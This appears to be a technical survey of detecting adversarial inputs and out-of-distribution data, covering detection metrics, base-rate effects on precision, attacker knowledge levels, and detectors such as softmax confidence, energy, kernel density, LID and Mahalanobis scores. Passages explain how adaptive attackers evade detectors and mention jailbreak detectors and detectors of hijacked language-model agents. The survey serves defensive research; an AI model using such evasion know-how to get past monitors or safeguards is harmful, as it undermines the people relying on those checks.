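# Detecting adversarial inputs under realistic constraints, and how this differs from detecting out-of-distribution data

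## Classifiers, detectors and how detection is measured

A classifier is a machine-learning model that learns from examples to sort inputs into categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, harmful and harmless programs, or loan applicants to approve and refuse. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered to make the model err. For example, a few black and white stickers on a road sign can make a vision model misread it, although a driver would still read it correctly. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike the examples the model learned from, such as a handwritten letter shown to a model trained only on digits, and it need not be intended to cause harm. A detector is a program that runs alongside the model and tries to flag both kinds of input before anyone acts on the model's answer.

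The same system can receive both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined web pages that a security company's working phishing detector could not classify with confidence. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), reports that in the same case, 100 of 4,600 uncertain pages were adversarial. Their creators had cropped, masked or blurred images without using mathematics.

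### A classifier and its scores

A loan applicant has a monthly income of 4,000 and monthly debt payments of 1,600, so their debt-to-income ratio is 0.40. The bank's model approves applicants with a ratio below 0.36 and therefore refuses this one. The model's input is a list of these three numbers, called features.

A classifier turns such a list into one raw score per class. These raw scores, the logits, can be any size and either sign. A function called the softmax then converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

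S_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_i is the logit of class i. The class with the largest value is the model's answer. Suppose the loan model always gives refusal a logit of 0 and gives approval a logit of 50 × (0.36 − ratio). For the applicant above, the approval logit is −2, and the softmax comes out at 0.12 for approval and 0.88 for refusal. At a ratio of 0.35 the approval logit would be 0.5 and approval would win with 0.62.

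A classifier can give a high softmax value to an input unlike its training data, so 0.88 should not be read as an 88% chance that the model is right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its top softmax value averaged 91%. This happens because the exponential in the softmax formula turns modest differences between logits into values near 1. The loan model has the same weakness. Given the accounts of a large farm with a ratio of 0.05, it approves the loan with a softmax value above 0.999, even if its training data held only salaried households.

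### Measuring a change

A perturbation is the difference between an original input and its altered version. Most attack research measures it with an L_p distance, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) lists the three usual choices. L0 is the number of features changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. The attacker must typically keep the distance within a budget, written ε.

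On the loan record, overwriting only the ratio with 0.35 gives an L0 of 1, and an L2 and L∞ of 0.05 each. Lowering the debt figure to 1,400 and recomputing the ratio also gives 0.35, but L0 is then 2, and L2 and L∞ are both about 200 because debt is measured in units of money. Rescaling the features to comparable ranges removes this effect of the units. Overwriting only the ratio is still the smaller change by L0 and L2, although it leaves the record's three numbers inconsistent with one another.

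Three attacks recur in the literature. All use the gradient, which gives the direction to nudge each feature to increase the model's error fastest.

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every feature by ε in whichever direction increases the error.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the result back inside the budget.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the class the attacker wants, by minimizing the distance together with a penalty computed from the logits.

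### A score and a threshold

A detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest detector, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline, needs only the classifier. It scores an input as more suspicious when the classifier's top softmax value is lower.

Suppose the bank flags every application whose top softmax value is under 0.70. The original record, at 0.88, passes. The record with its ratio altered to 0.35 has a top value of 0.62, so the detector flags it. But an honest applicant with a ratio of 0.37 is refused, also with a top value of 0.62, so no threshold on that value can separate the two records.

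Two rates describe the trade-off in every detector. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of attacked or OOD inputs that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs that it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both. Plotting one rate against the other for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked or OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

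The digit classifier's average confidence on noise was 91%, but its confidence on genuine digits was usually even higher, so the baseline still distinguished noise from digits with an AUROC of 0.90. The AUROC for distinguishing handwritten letters from digits was 0.96.

A detector's AUROC depends on which ordinary and suspicious inputs it is tested on, so a score for detecting adversarial inputs is incomplete without the name of the attack. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), one detector on one image classifier had an AUROC of 0.982 against PGD, 0.972 against AutoAttack (a standard bundle of strong attacks) and only 0.880 against FGSM, the crudest of the three.

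Researchers on OOD detection often also report the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR95, where lower is better. *MorphSNN* (2026) treats OOD inputs as the positives, so its FPR95 is the share of ordinary inputs flagged when the threshold is set to flag 95% of OOD inputs. But researchers have never agreed on which class to treat as positive. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) counts ordinary images as positives, as does *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026). The choice changes FPR95 but not the AUROC. Liang and colleagues report cutting FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3% in one experiment, which means that at a threshold accepting 95% of ordinary images, the share of OOD images also accepted fell to 4.3%. With OOD inputs as the positives, the same result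 is a true positive rate of 95.7% at a false positive rate of 5%.

A detector in use needs a single threshold, and the AUROC can be badly misleading about how well it performs there. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. Defenders normally have many ordinary inputs and few attacks, so they set the threshold using the ordinary ones. For a 5% false positive rate, they choose the score that 95% of ordinary inputs fall below. One detector calibrated this way on 200 curated prompts flagged between 12% and 27% of real users' harmless prompts, depending on the language model it was monitoring.

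Recalibrating on real traffic brought the false positive rate back to about 5%. On one language model, however, the detector caught only 11% of one family of attacks, despite an AUROC of 0.942 for that family. Nearly all of the family's scores were just below the threshold, and lowering it enough to raise the false positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have caught every attack. A detector can therefore rank attacks well but still miss most of them, which is visible only when the true positive rate is reported at a stated false positive rate.

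### When attacks are rare

When attacks are rare, even a detector with good true and false positive rates can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system receives one million inputs a day, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 90 attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs. Only about 0.9% of the 10,089 alarms are attacks.

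The share of alarms that are right is the precision. If π is the share of inputs that are attacks, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Because 1 − π is nearly 1 and π is tiny, the false positive rate dominates. Catching all 100 attacks instead of 90 would leave precision still below 1%. Cutting false positives tenfold, to 0.1%, lifts it to 8%. For half the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in 100,000.

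Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument for computer break-ins. He imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false positive rate of one in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be, and Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring the alarms well before that point. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning intrusion detectors still had false positive rates of around one in 100, and only rarely one in 1,000.

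A detector's precision depends on the share of inputs that are attacks. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives an example with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, in which attacks make up 1% of traffic and precision is 47.6%. The AUROC would not change, because it compares the scores of one attack and one ordinary input, regardless of how common each is. How much precision is enough depends on how disruptive a false alarm is. Low precision may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a phone call to confirm a large bank transfer, but it is harder to accept if an alarm blocks routine calls.

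Published test sets usually contain a larger share of attacks than real traffic does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for language-model agents hijacked by an attacker. In the test sets that included both normal and anomalous examples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the total. In their own experiments, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of only 0.076 when attacks made up 2% of sessions, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. Precision also varied between 0.039 and 0.117 depending on the proportion of ordinary sessions that were harmless but looked suspicious.

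*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall, and drawing performance curves only up to false positive rates that a team could handle. It also cautions that precision is misleading if the test set contains a larger share of attacks than the real world does. This problem can be avoided by measuring the two rates and using the formula above to compute precision for a range of plausible attack shares.

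### What the attacker knows

These rates mean little unless we specify who is attacking. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers by what they know about the detector.

The unaware attacker (their "zero-knowledge" adversary) may know everything about the classifier but doesn't know that a detector exists. This attacker lowers the loan record's ratio to 0.35, just enough for approval, and the softmax detector with its cut-off at 0.70 flags the result.

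A second attacker knows what kind of detector the bank uses and how the bank trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data. This attacker usually trains a stand-in detector on similar data, finds an input that defeats it, and hopes the same input defeats the bank's detector. Because the attacker doesn't know the cut-off, it is sensible to leave a margin. A ratio of 0.30 gives approval a softmax value of 0.95, which would pass most cut-offs.

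The fully informed attacker knows the parameters of both the classifier and the detector and can optimize against both at once. A ratio of 0.34 is enough for this attacker because it yields 0.73, which narrowly passes the cut-off.

An adaptive attack is designed to evade a detector the attacker knows about, whether or not the attacker has its parameters. Carlini and Wagner recommend testing the unaware attacker first, then the fully informed one, then the partly informed one. If the unaware attacker succeeds, the detector has failed and no further tests are needed. If the fully informed attacker fails, attackers who know less will fail too. The partly informed attacker is therefore worth testing only when the unaware attacker fails and the fully informed one succeeds.

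NIST also classifies attackers by how much they know about the system as a whole. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers, and a gray-box attacker falls in between. Recent black-box methods can often evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries.

Researchers disagree about which attacker a test should assume. NIST says every defense should be tested against strong adaptive attacks, because many past defenses held only until someone attacked them properly. *GraphRectify* (2026), a paper on moving a detector from one neural network to another, includes a final test of this kind, with attacks that try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Many evaluations still omit adaptive attackers, and only one of the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues audited included them. Apruzzese and colleagues, however,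 argue that attackers with limited knowledge are more common in practice, and that a defense that stops only them still has value.

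## When an input is adversarial and when it is out of distribution

The loan applicant whose debt-to-income ratio was 0.40 applies again. The new application lists monthly debt payments of 1,400 and a ratio of 0.35, and the bank's model approves it. The approval is correct if the applicant has paid off some debt, but the record is adversarial if they still pay 1,600 and falsified the figure. The model receives the same three numbers either way, so whether the record is adversarial depends on facts that are not in it.

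### Two definitions

A survey by Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Data*, gives the usual formal definition. An altered input x' = x + δ is adversarial for a model f if

‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and f(x') ≠ f(x)

where δ is the perturbation and ε the budget. This makes "adversarial" relative to a model. A stricter bank that refuses every ratio above 0.33 would refuse the falsified record too, so the record is not adversarial for that bank's model.

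The formula leaves out the true label, and an honest repayment of debt also satisfies it. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, supply the missing condition for the class of attacks they study. If y is the correct class of the original, they require that

f(x') ≠ y, while p(y | x') > p(y' | x') for every other class y'

where p(y | x') is the real probability that the altered input belongs to class y. The model must be wrong, and the original class must still be the right answer.

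Neither formula includes intention. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) adds it to the definition by requiring that somebody crafted the input to fool a model. This is easy to establish in experiments, because the researchers run the attack themselves.

The definition of OOD contains none of these three elements. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, 2023) writes it as p_train(x) ≠ p_ood(x), meaning that the input comes from a different distribution than the training data. A farm's accounts are OOD for a dataset of salaried households even if no one has trained a model on that dataset. They remain OOD if a model trained on it approves the farm's loan and the farm repays it in full.

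Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that defining out-of-distribution data as data from "a different distribution" is too broad. They distinguish transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and warn that progress on one kind can be mistaken for progress on all of them.

### A change of meaning and a change of appearance

Most work on detection uses a coarser division. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines it using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and labels Y. In a semantic shift, new classes appear, so both P(Y) and P(X) change. In a covariate shift, the classes stay the same and only P(X) changes. Mukhoti adds that p(y | x), the probability of each class given the input, also stays the same in a covariate shift.

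For a classifier of handwritten digits, a handwritten letter is a semantic shift and a typed 7 is a covariate shift. The typed 7 still has a correct label, so ideally the model classifies it correctly, and flagging it is second best. None of the ten digits is a correct label for the letter, so flagging it is the only good outcome.

Some inputs are neither adversarial nor out of distribution. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) collects photographs that each show two classes from the training data, so no single label is right. If a system that screens images for dangerous objects labels a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat", it identifies an object that is there but misses the knife.

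An adversarial perturbation changes an input's appearance but not its class, so Yang and colleagues classify it as a covariate shift. Karunanayake and colleagues do too, and they place it closest to the training data, followed by changes of style and then changes of domain. This grouping is of limited practical help because, as Serban and colleagues point out, the common techniques for helping neural networks handle covariate shift do not help against adversarial inputs.

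### Four cases

Since the two definitions are independent, an input can satisfy both, either or neither.

| | In distribution | Out of distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody tried to cause an error** | A new handwritten digit, sent to a digit classifier | A selfie, sent to a food classifier |
| **Somebody tried to cause an error** | An object rendered from a camera position chosen to make the model fail | A picture of no known class, altered to get a chosen answer |

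The selfie is an example from Yang and colleagues. The user who uploads it may only have picked the wrong file.

The camera example comes from Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*. They rendered about 500,000 training images of 3D objects, choosing the camera and lighting settings at random from fixed ranges. Because they knew the training distribution exactly, they could confine their search for failures to it, and they added no noise to the images. For over 71% of the images that the model had classified correctly, they found a camera position that made it fail, with an average change in position of only 1.83%. Changing the lighting made it fail for 42%.

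These models were only 58% to 82% accurate on ordinary renderings of the same objects, so an error was always close by. But on a much simpler artificial task, the search also found an error near almost every correctly classified point, even though the models' accuracy exceeded 99%.

*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) covers the remaining case, describing attacks that start from OOD pictures and alter them until the model gives a class the attacker chose. Against ordinary models, these attacks worked about as well as attacks that start from in-distribution pictures. They were up to four times as successful against a model with adversarial training, which means that its developers included attacked inputs in the training data. Those inputs were all made from in-distribution pictures. The true-label condition cannot apply to an altered OOD picture because the picture has no correct class. Any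 class the model gives is wrong, and the picture is adversarial because the attacker steered the model to a particular one.

### Natural errors, identical pixels and noise

In May 2016 a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The vision system had mistaken the trailer's white side for bright sky. Karunanayake and colleagues call this a natural adversarial example, but nobody had altered the trailer to fool the car, so by the definition above it was an ordinary error. Whether the scene was OOD depends on how many white trailers under bright skies were in the training data.

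Errors like this one raise the separate question of whether the model is wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) calls the task of catching such errors "out-of-model-scope detection". In its experiments, very good results on OOD data could give a false impression of safety and did not show which detector was best at catching errors. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) merges this task with OOD detection by asking an OOD detector to reject whatever the classifier cannot handle. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives a mathematical reason to keep the two tasks separate. It proves that the best strategy has to trade off catching misclassified inputs against catching OOD ones, and therefore combines two scores, while existing methods produce one.

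An attacker could produce an image identical, pixel for pixel, to a natural photograph that the model misclassifies. Only the attacker's copy is adversarial, but a detector that receives only the image must give both the same score. Such a detector can look for traces that attacks tend to leave, but it cannot detect an attack that leaves none, such as the falsified loan record.

Noise is OOD for any dataset of real images, even if a classifier labels it with high confidence. It is adversarial only if somebody designed it to get a particular answer, for example by adjusting it until the model labeled it "7" with near certainty. Such confidence can come from the exponential in the softmax, but also from the features the classifier has learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a classifier of cats and dogs has learned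 only the features that distinguish cats from dogs. If an airplane happens to have some of those features, the classifier may label it confidently.

### What "out of distribution" means for a single input

A distribution describes a source of many inputs, and two different sources can produce the same input. Kindermans and Staats (2022) remark in *When adversarial examples are excusable* that the notion of OOD "applies poorly to individual images". A detector must still decide about one input at a time.

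*Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) formulates detection as a hypothesis test. The detector assumes that the input came from the training distribution and rejects this assumption if the input falls in a region chosen beforehand. The size of the region fixes the false positive rate but not the true positive rate, as with a threshold set on ordinary inputs.

Rejecting inputs that have low probability density under the training distribution can miss out-of-distribution data. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) gives an example. Suppose the training data are numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a second source produces numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The second source's numbers cluster near 0, where the training density is highest, so their average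 density under the training distribution is higher than that of the training data themselves.

The same thing happens with images. A density model fitted to CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave pictures of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test photographs. Zhang and Wischik conclude that low density identifies outliers, which are unusual inputs from any source, and that this is a different task from OOD detection. Outliers can include rare but genuine training examples and may not include house numbers.

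They recommend comparing two densities. If α is the share of inputs that are OOD and LR = p_out(x) / p_in(x) is the likelihood ratio, then

P(OOD | x) = α × LR / (α × LR + 1 − α)

Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD and a certain input is 50 times as likely under the OOD source as under the training source. The probability that this input is OOD is about one in three. A test that thresholds the ratio of these two likelihoods catches at least as many OOD inputs as any other test that rejects the same fraction of ordinary inputs. But the density of the OOD source, p_out, is normally unknown, so every practical method must substitute something for it. Using the training density alone is equivalent to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible inputs.

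### Do adversarial inputs come from another distribution?

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argue in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial inputs must follow a different distribution from the one the classifier learned, because otherwise the classifier would get them right.

To test this, they compared batches of attacked inputs with batches of clean training data. Their statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy, is the largest difference between the two batches' averages that any function in a flexible family produces. They resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large a difference chance alone would produce. They counted an attack as confidently detected at a given batch size if the test found a difference in all 200 repetitions.

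On handwritten digits, detecting FGSM required batches of 50 images. Detecting an attack that changed about 20 pixels per image required batches of 100, and detecting one against a different type of classifier required only 10. An attack on decision trees changed one pixel on average and went undetected even in batches of 500.

A difference between groups of inputs does not show that any single input is out of distribution (OOD). For example, a classifier with 99% accuracy misclassifies 1% of ordinary test images. Those images differ as a group from the rest, but they all came from the training distribution.

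The measurements also suggest that the statistic tracks how much an image has changed, whether or not the change is adversarial. Clean test digits had a discrepancy of 0.105 from the training data, and the stronger version of FGSM raised it to 0.603. Blurring the digits, which was not an attack, raised it to 1.021. The one-pixel attack produced a discrepancy of 0.100, slightly below the clean value.

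Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the test cannot identify the attacked inputs within a batch, so they trained a separate detector to do that. They also note that later attacks, which take more computation, evade their approach.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) claim in *PixelDefend* that adversarial inputs mostly lie where the training distribution has low density. They estimated density with PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the resulting probabilities. They then compared each new image's density with those of the N training images. If T training images have a density no higher than the new image's, its p-value is (T + 1) / (N + 1). For example, if T is 499 and N is 49,999, the p-value is 0.01.

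Attacks that changed each CIFAR-10 pixel by at most 3% of its range systematically lowered the density PixelCNN assigned to the images, typically by several orders of magnitude, even though PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the classifier under attack. The drop was clearest for attacks that made larger changes and weaker for the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Random noise of the same size also lowered the density, but accuracy fell only from 92% on clean images to 87%. It fell to 15% under FGSM and 0% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Low density therefore does not make an image adversarial, although it can be a useful sign of tampering. The house numbers also show that an OOD image can have a high density.

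Song and colleagues built a defense, PixelDefend, on their hypothesis. It searches near each incoming image for a version with higher density and passes that version to the classifier. They reported 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried at this perturbation size, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an attack that cut it to 9%. In that test, the classifier mislabeled images that PixelDefend had already moved toward higher density, so moving an image in that direction does not seem to reliably undo an attack.

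### On and off the data manifold

Almost none of the ways to color a grid of pixels look like a letter or a face. Researchers often assume that natural images lie on a thin surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. A few variables, such as a letter's font, slant and size, describe a position on this surface. Moving along the surface gives another plausible letter, but an image off the surface is one the data source would never produce.

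Stutz and colleagues tested whether adversarial examples leave the data manifold, using a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. They generated images of the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes of size. They then attacked classifiers with PGD and computed the nearest point on the manifold to each adversarial image. That point was almost always the original image. The attacks had moved images off the manifold at nearly a right angle, so the results had zero probability under the data distribution.

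Stutz and colleagues also attacked from within the manifold, by perturbing the underlying variables and generating a new letter from them. These attacks were harder to find. Their success rate fell along with the error on ordinary test images as the training set grew, while PGD's hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial inputs are simply generalization errors, the mistakes that any imperfect model makes on new data, found by deliberate search.

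Kindermans and Staats trained a classifier on 66 million images to tell whether a drawn curve crosses itself, a task for which a computer can work out the right answer for any curve. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary curves was 98.75%. A pixel attack that was very hard to see cut accuracy to 12.86%, while the most effective attack along the manifold cut it only to 94.8%. The errors that remained were mostly close calls that people would also find difficult. Training on images with random pixel noise, which in effect thickens the manifold, removed most of the errors caused by pixel attacks.

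The high success rates of Madan and colleagues do not necessarily contradict this, because they used far fewer images and less accurate models. On their artificial task, models also began to resist attack once the training set was large enough. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of examples required almost a hundredfold, and 10 million were not enough at 500 dimensions. When they retrained one of the resistant models from new random starting weights, however, the attack succeeded 99% of the time. More data generally reduces on-manifold errors but does not guarantee a resistant model.

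The main objection to all the manifold results is that nobody knows the manifold of natural photographs. Stutz and colleagues had to approximate it for their real datasets, and concede that some of their "on-manifold" images are not strictly on it. Kindermans and Staats point out that lenses and image compression leave artifacts, which makes it very hard to tell whether a slightly odd photograph is on or off the manifold.

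### Small changes that keep the meaning

A picture of a cat with an invisible perturbation is still a picture of a cat. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) attacks OOD detectors with such perturbations, and assumes that they don't change whether a picture is in distribution either. Karunanayake and colleagues later formalized this by requiring a detector to make the same decision on x and x + δ for every perturbation δ within the budget.

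Song and colleagues count it as a successful detection when they can use PixelCNN's density to identify an attacked image of a cat, but under the requirement, a detector that labels the same image OOD has made a mistake.

The requirement that no small step change an input's status cannot hold everywhere, because a long enough series of small steps could then turn a picture of a cat into static without the picture ever becoming OOD. The requirement is consistent only if the in-distribution and OOD inputs under consideration are more than twice the perturbation budget apart. Pictures of cats and static are easily that far apart, but an in-distribution loan record and a similar OOD one might not be.

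Much of the disagreement comes from using "OOD" for different kinds of shift. If it means a new class, a perturbed image of a cat is in distribution, as Chen and colleagues hold. If it means any change in p(x), most unconstrained attacks produce OOD inputs, which measurements by Song and colleagues and by Stutz and colleagues support. Attacks confined to the data manifold produce inputs that are in distribution under both definitions.

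Classifying adversarial inputs as out of distribution (OOD) does not determine whether a given detector will catch them. Guille-Escuret and colleagues counted adversarial perturbations as one of five kinds of OOD input and tested existing detectors on all five. On one image classifier, a score called ViM had an AUROC of 0.96 for images of new classes and 0.57 for attacked images. The score that did best on attacked images averages the distance to the training data over the network's layers. Its AUROC was 0.86 on those images but 0.26, much worse than guessing, on photographs showing two known classes.

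## What detectors measure, and which signals serve both tasks

Detectors of adversarial inputs measure a property that attacks tend to change, such as the classifier's confidence. OOD detectors often use the same measurements. One score can serve both tasks only if attacks and unfamiliar data both change the property it measures.

Many scores use the classifier's internal features, which are the numbers that each layer of the neural network computes from the previous layer's numbers. The network computes its logits from the last set of internal features, f(x).

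### A second classifier

The most direct approach treats detection as another classification problem. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier in the usual way, then attacked every training image with a single method, which gave them equal numbers of clean and attacked images. They froze the classifier and trained a small second network, attached to one of its layers, to tell the two kinds of image apart. The second network outputs an estimated probability that the input is adversarial.

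This approach requires only that attacks leave some regular pattern that training can find. A detector may also be able to find the pattern without using the classifier's internals. *FeatureLens* (2025) describes simple detectors that use 51 measurements of the image itself, including its frequencies, edges and textures.

The drawback is that the defender needs attacked examples in advance. Metzen and colleagues found that a detector trained on one attack also recognized similar and weaker ones. But Feinman, Curtin and colleagues object in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017) that nobody knows how much of the range of possible attacks such training covers. According to *MagNet* (2017), an earlier trained detector raised many false alarms when trained only on slight perturbations, and missed slight perturbations when trained on large ones.

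The OOD counterpart is a classifier with an extra class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained one on pictures of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It put bottles and cans in the extra class but was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. Outlier exposure instead trains the classifier to spread its softmax values evenly over the known classes when given a picture from a chosen OOD set. This improved detection of most new classes but cut accuracy by over 10% on known classes whose appearance had changed.

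### Confidence and energy

Softmax confidence requires no attacked or OOD examples, only ordinary inputs to set the threshold. To detect an attack, it relies on the altered input ending up close to the boundary between two classes, where the model is unsure, but some attacks push the input well past it. Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack with settings that made the wrong class only slightly more probable than the right one, and softmax confidence detected it with an AUROC of 0.96. When PGD pushed the same network to confident errors, the AUROC was 0.50.

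The energy score uses the logits without converting them to probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ_j exp(z_j)

Higher energy is more suspicious. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy also depends on their overall level. The loan applicant with a ratio of 0.40 has logits of 0 for refusal and −2 for approval, so the top softmax value is 0.88 and the energy is −0.13. Logits of −10 and −12 would give the same softmax value but an energy of 9.87. Such an input matches neither class strongly, which can be seen from the energy but not from the softmax value.

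Energy does not help detect an unfamiliar input that produces a large logit. The farm with a ratio of 0.05 has an approval logit of 15.5 and an energy of −15.5, so it looks less suspicious than the salaried applicant.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, heavily altered CIFAR-10 photographs while making sure that the classifier still labeled them correctly. In a pilot, five people recognized only 8% of the most altered images, but the classifier labeled all of them correctly with almost complete confidence. Softmax confidence and energy flagged none of them at a 5% false positive rate. These images are unlike anything in the training data, but they are not adversarial as defined here because the model still gives the original label.

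### Density and dimension inside the network

Feinman and colleagues assumed that an attack pushes an input off the data manifold. It leaves the region of its own class without fully entering the region of another. To detect this, they compared the input's internal features with those of training examples from the class the model predicts, t:

K(x) = Σ_{x_i in class t} exp(−‖f(x) − f(x_i)‖² / σ²)

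Each training example adds almost 1 to this kernel density if it is very close to the input and almost 0 if it is far away, so a low total is suspicious. The constant σ sets how quickly the contribution fades with distance.

The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps. In a test on several handwritten digits, the density under the correct class fell and the density under the wrong class rose as the attack progressed. The two densities usually crossed at about the point where the model's prediction changed.

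If the attack brings the digit very close to the wrong class, the density is high and the density score misses it. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a measure of uncertainty. They ran each input through the network 50 times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measured how much the outputs varied. This can catch inputs near a class boundary, but an input that is close to the wrong class and far from any boundary can still escape both scores. They combined the two scores with a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each, and reached an AUROC of 0.926 on digits.

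Density can also miss a difference in how the neighbors are arranged. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, give an example with a normal and an adversarial point. Both have 50 neighbors nearby, the same average distance to them and the same kernel density. What differs is how fast the number of neighbors grows with distance. Doubling the radius of a disk multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight, so the growth rate reveals the number of dimensions. The estimate from the distances r_1 to r_k of the k nearest neighbors is

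LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ_i log(r_i / r_k)]⁻¹

where LID stands for local intrinsic dimensionality. Neighbors at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give 1.7. Neighbors at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 give 8.5, because in a space of many dimensions most of the volume lies near the outer edge. In the example by Ma and colleagues, the normal point scores 1.53 and the adversarial one 4.36.

The proposed explanation is that natural data vary in relatively few directions, while an attacker can usually change every coordinate and so moves the input into a region of higher dimension. This reasoning is weaker for an attacker who can alter only a few features. The detector also needs examples of normal, noisy and attacked inputs to train a classifier that combines the estimates from different layers.

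Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) found in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* that LID was ineffective when the attacker had crafted the inputs against a different model. In *GradID*, Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki (2025) estimate the dimension from the model's gradients and report detecting more than 92% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

### One Mahalanobis score for both tasks

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed using one score for both tasks. For each class c, they average the internal features of its training examples to get a mean, μ_c. They also compute a covariance matrix, Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The score is

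M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, negated so that lower values are more suspicious. The factor Σ⁻¹ scales the distance by the usual spread. With a single feature that has a standard deviation of 2, an input 6 units from the mean is three standard deviations away and scores −9. With several features, an unusual combination can get a low score even if each value is ordinary.

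The justification starts from the fact that if the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax. The converse does not follow, so a softmax classifier's features need not be normal, and Lee and colleagues say only that they might be. As evidence, they show that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean is about as accurate as using the softmax.

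The full method has two more steps. Before scoring, it nudges the input slightly in the direction that raises M, which tends to separate ordinary and OOD inputs further. It then computes the score at several layers and adds the results:

score(x) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

where α_ℓ is the weight of layer ℓ.

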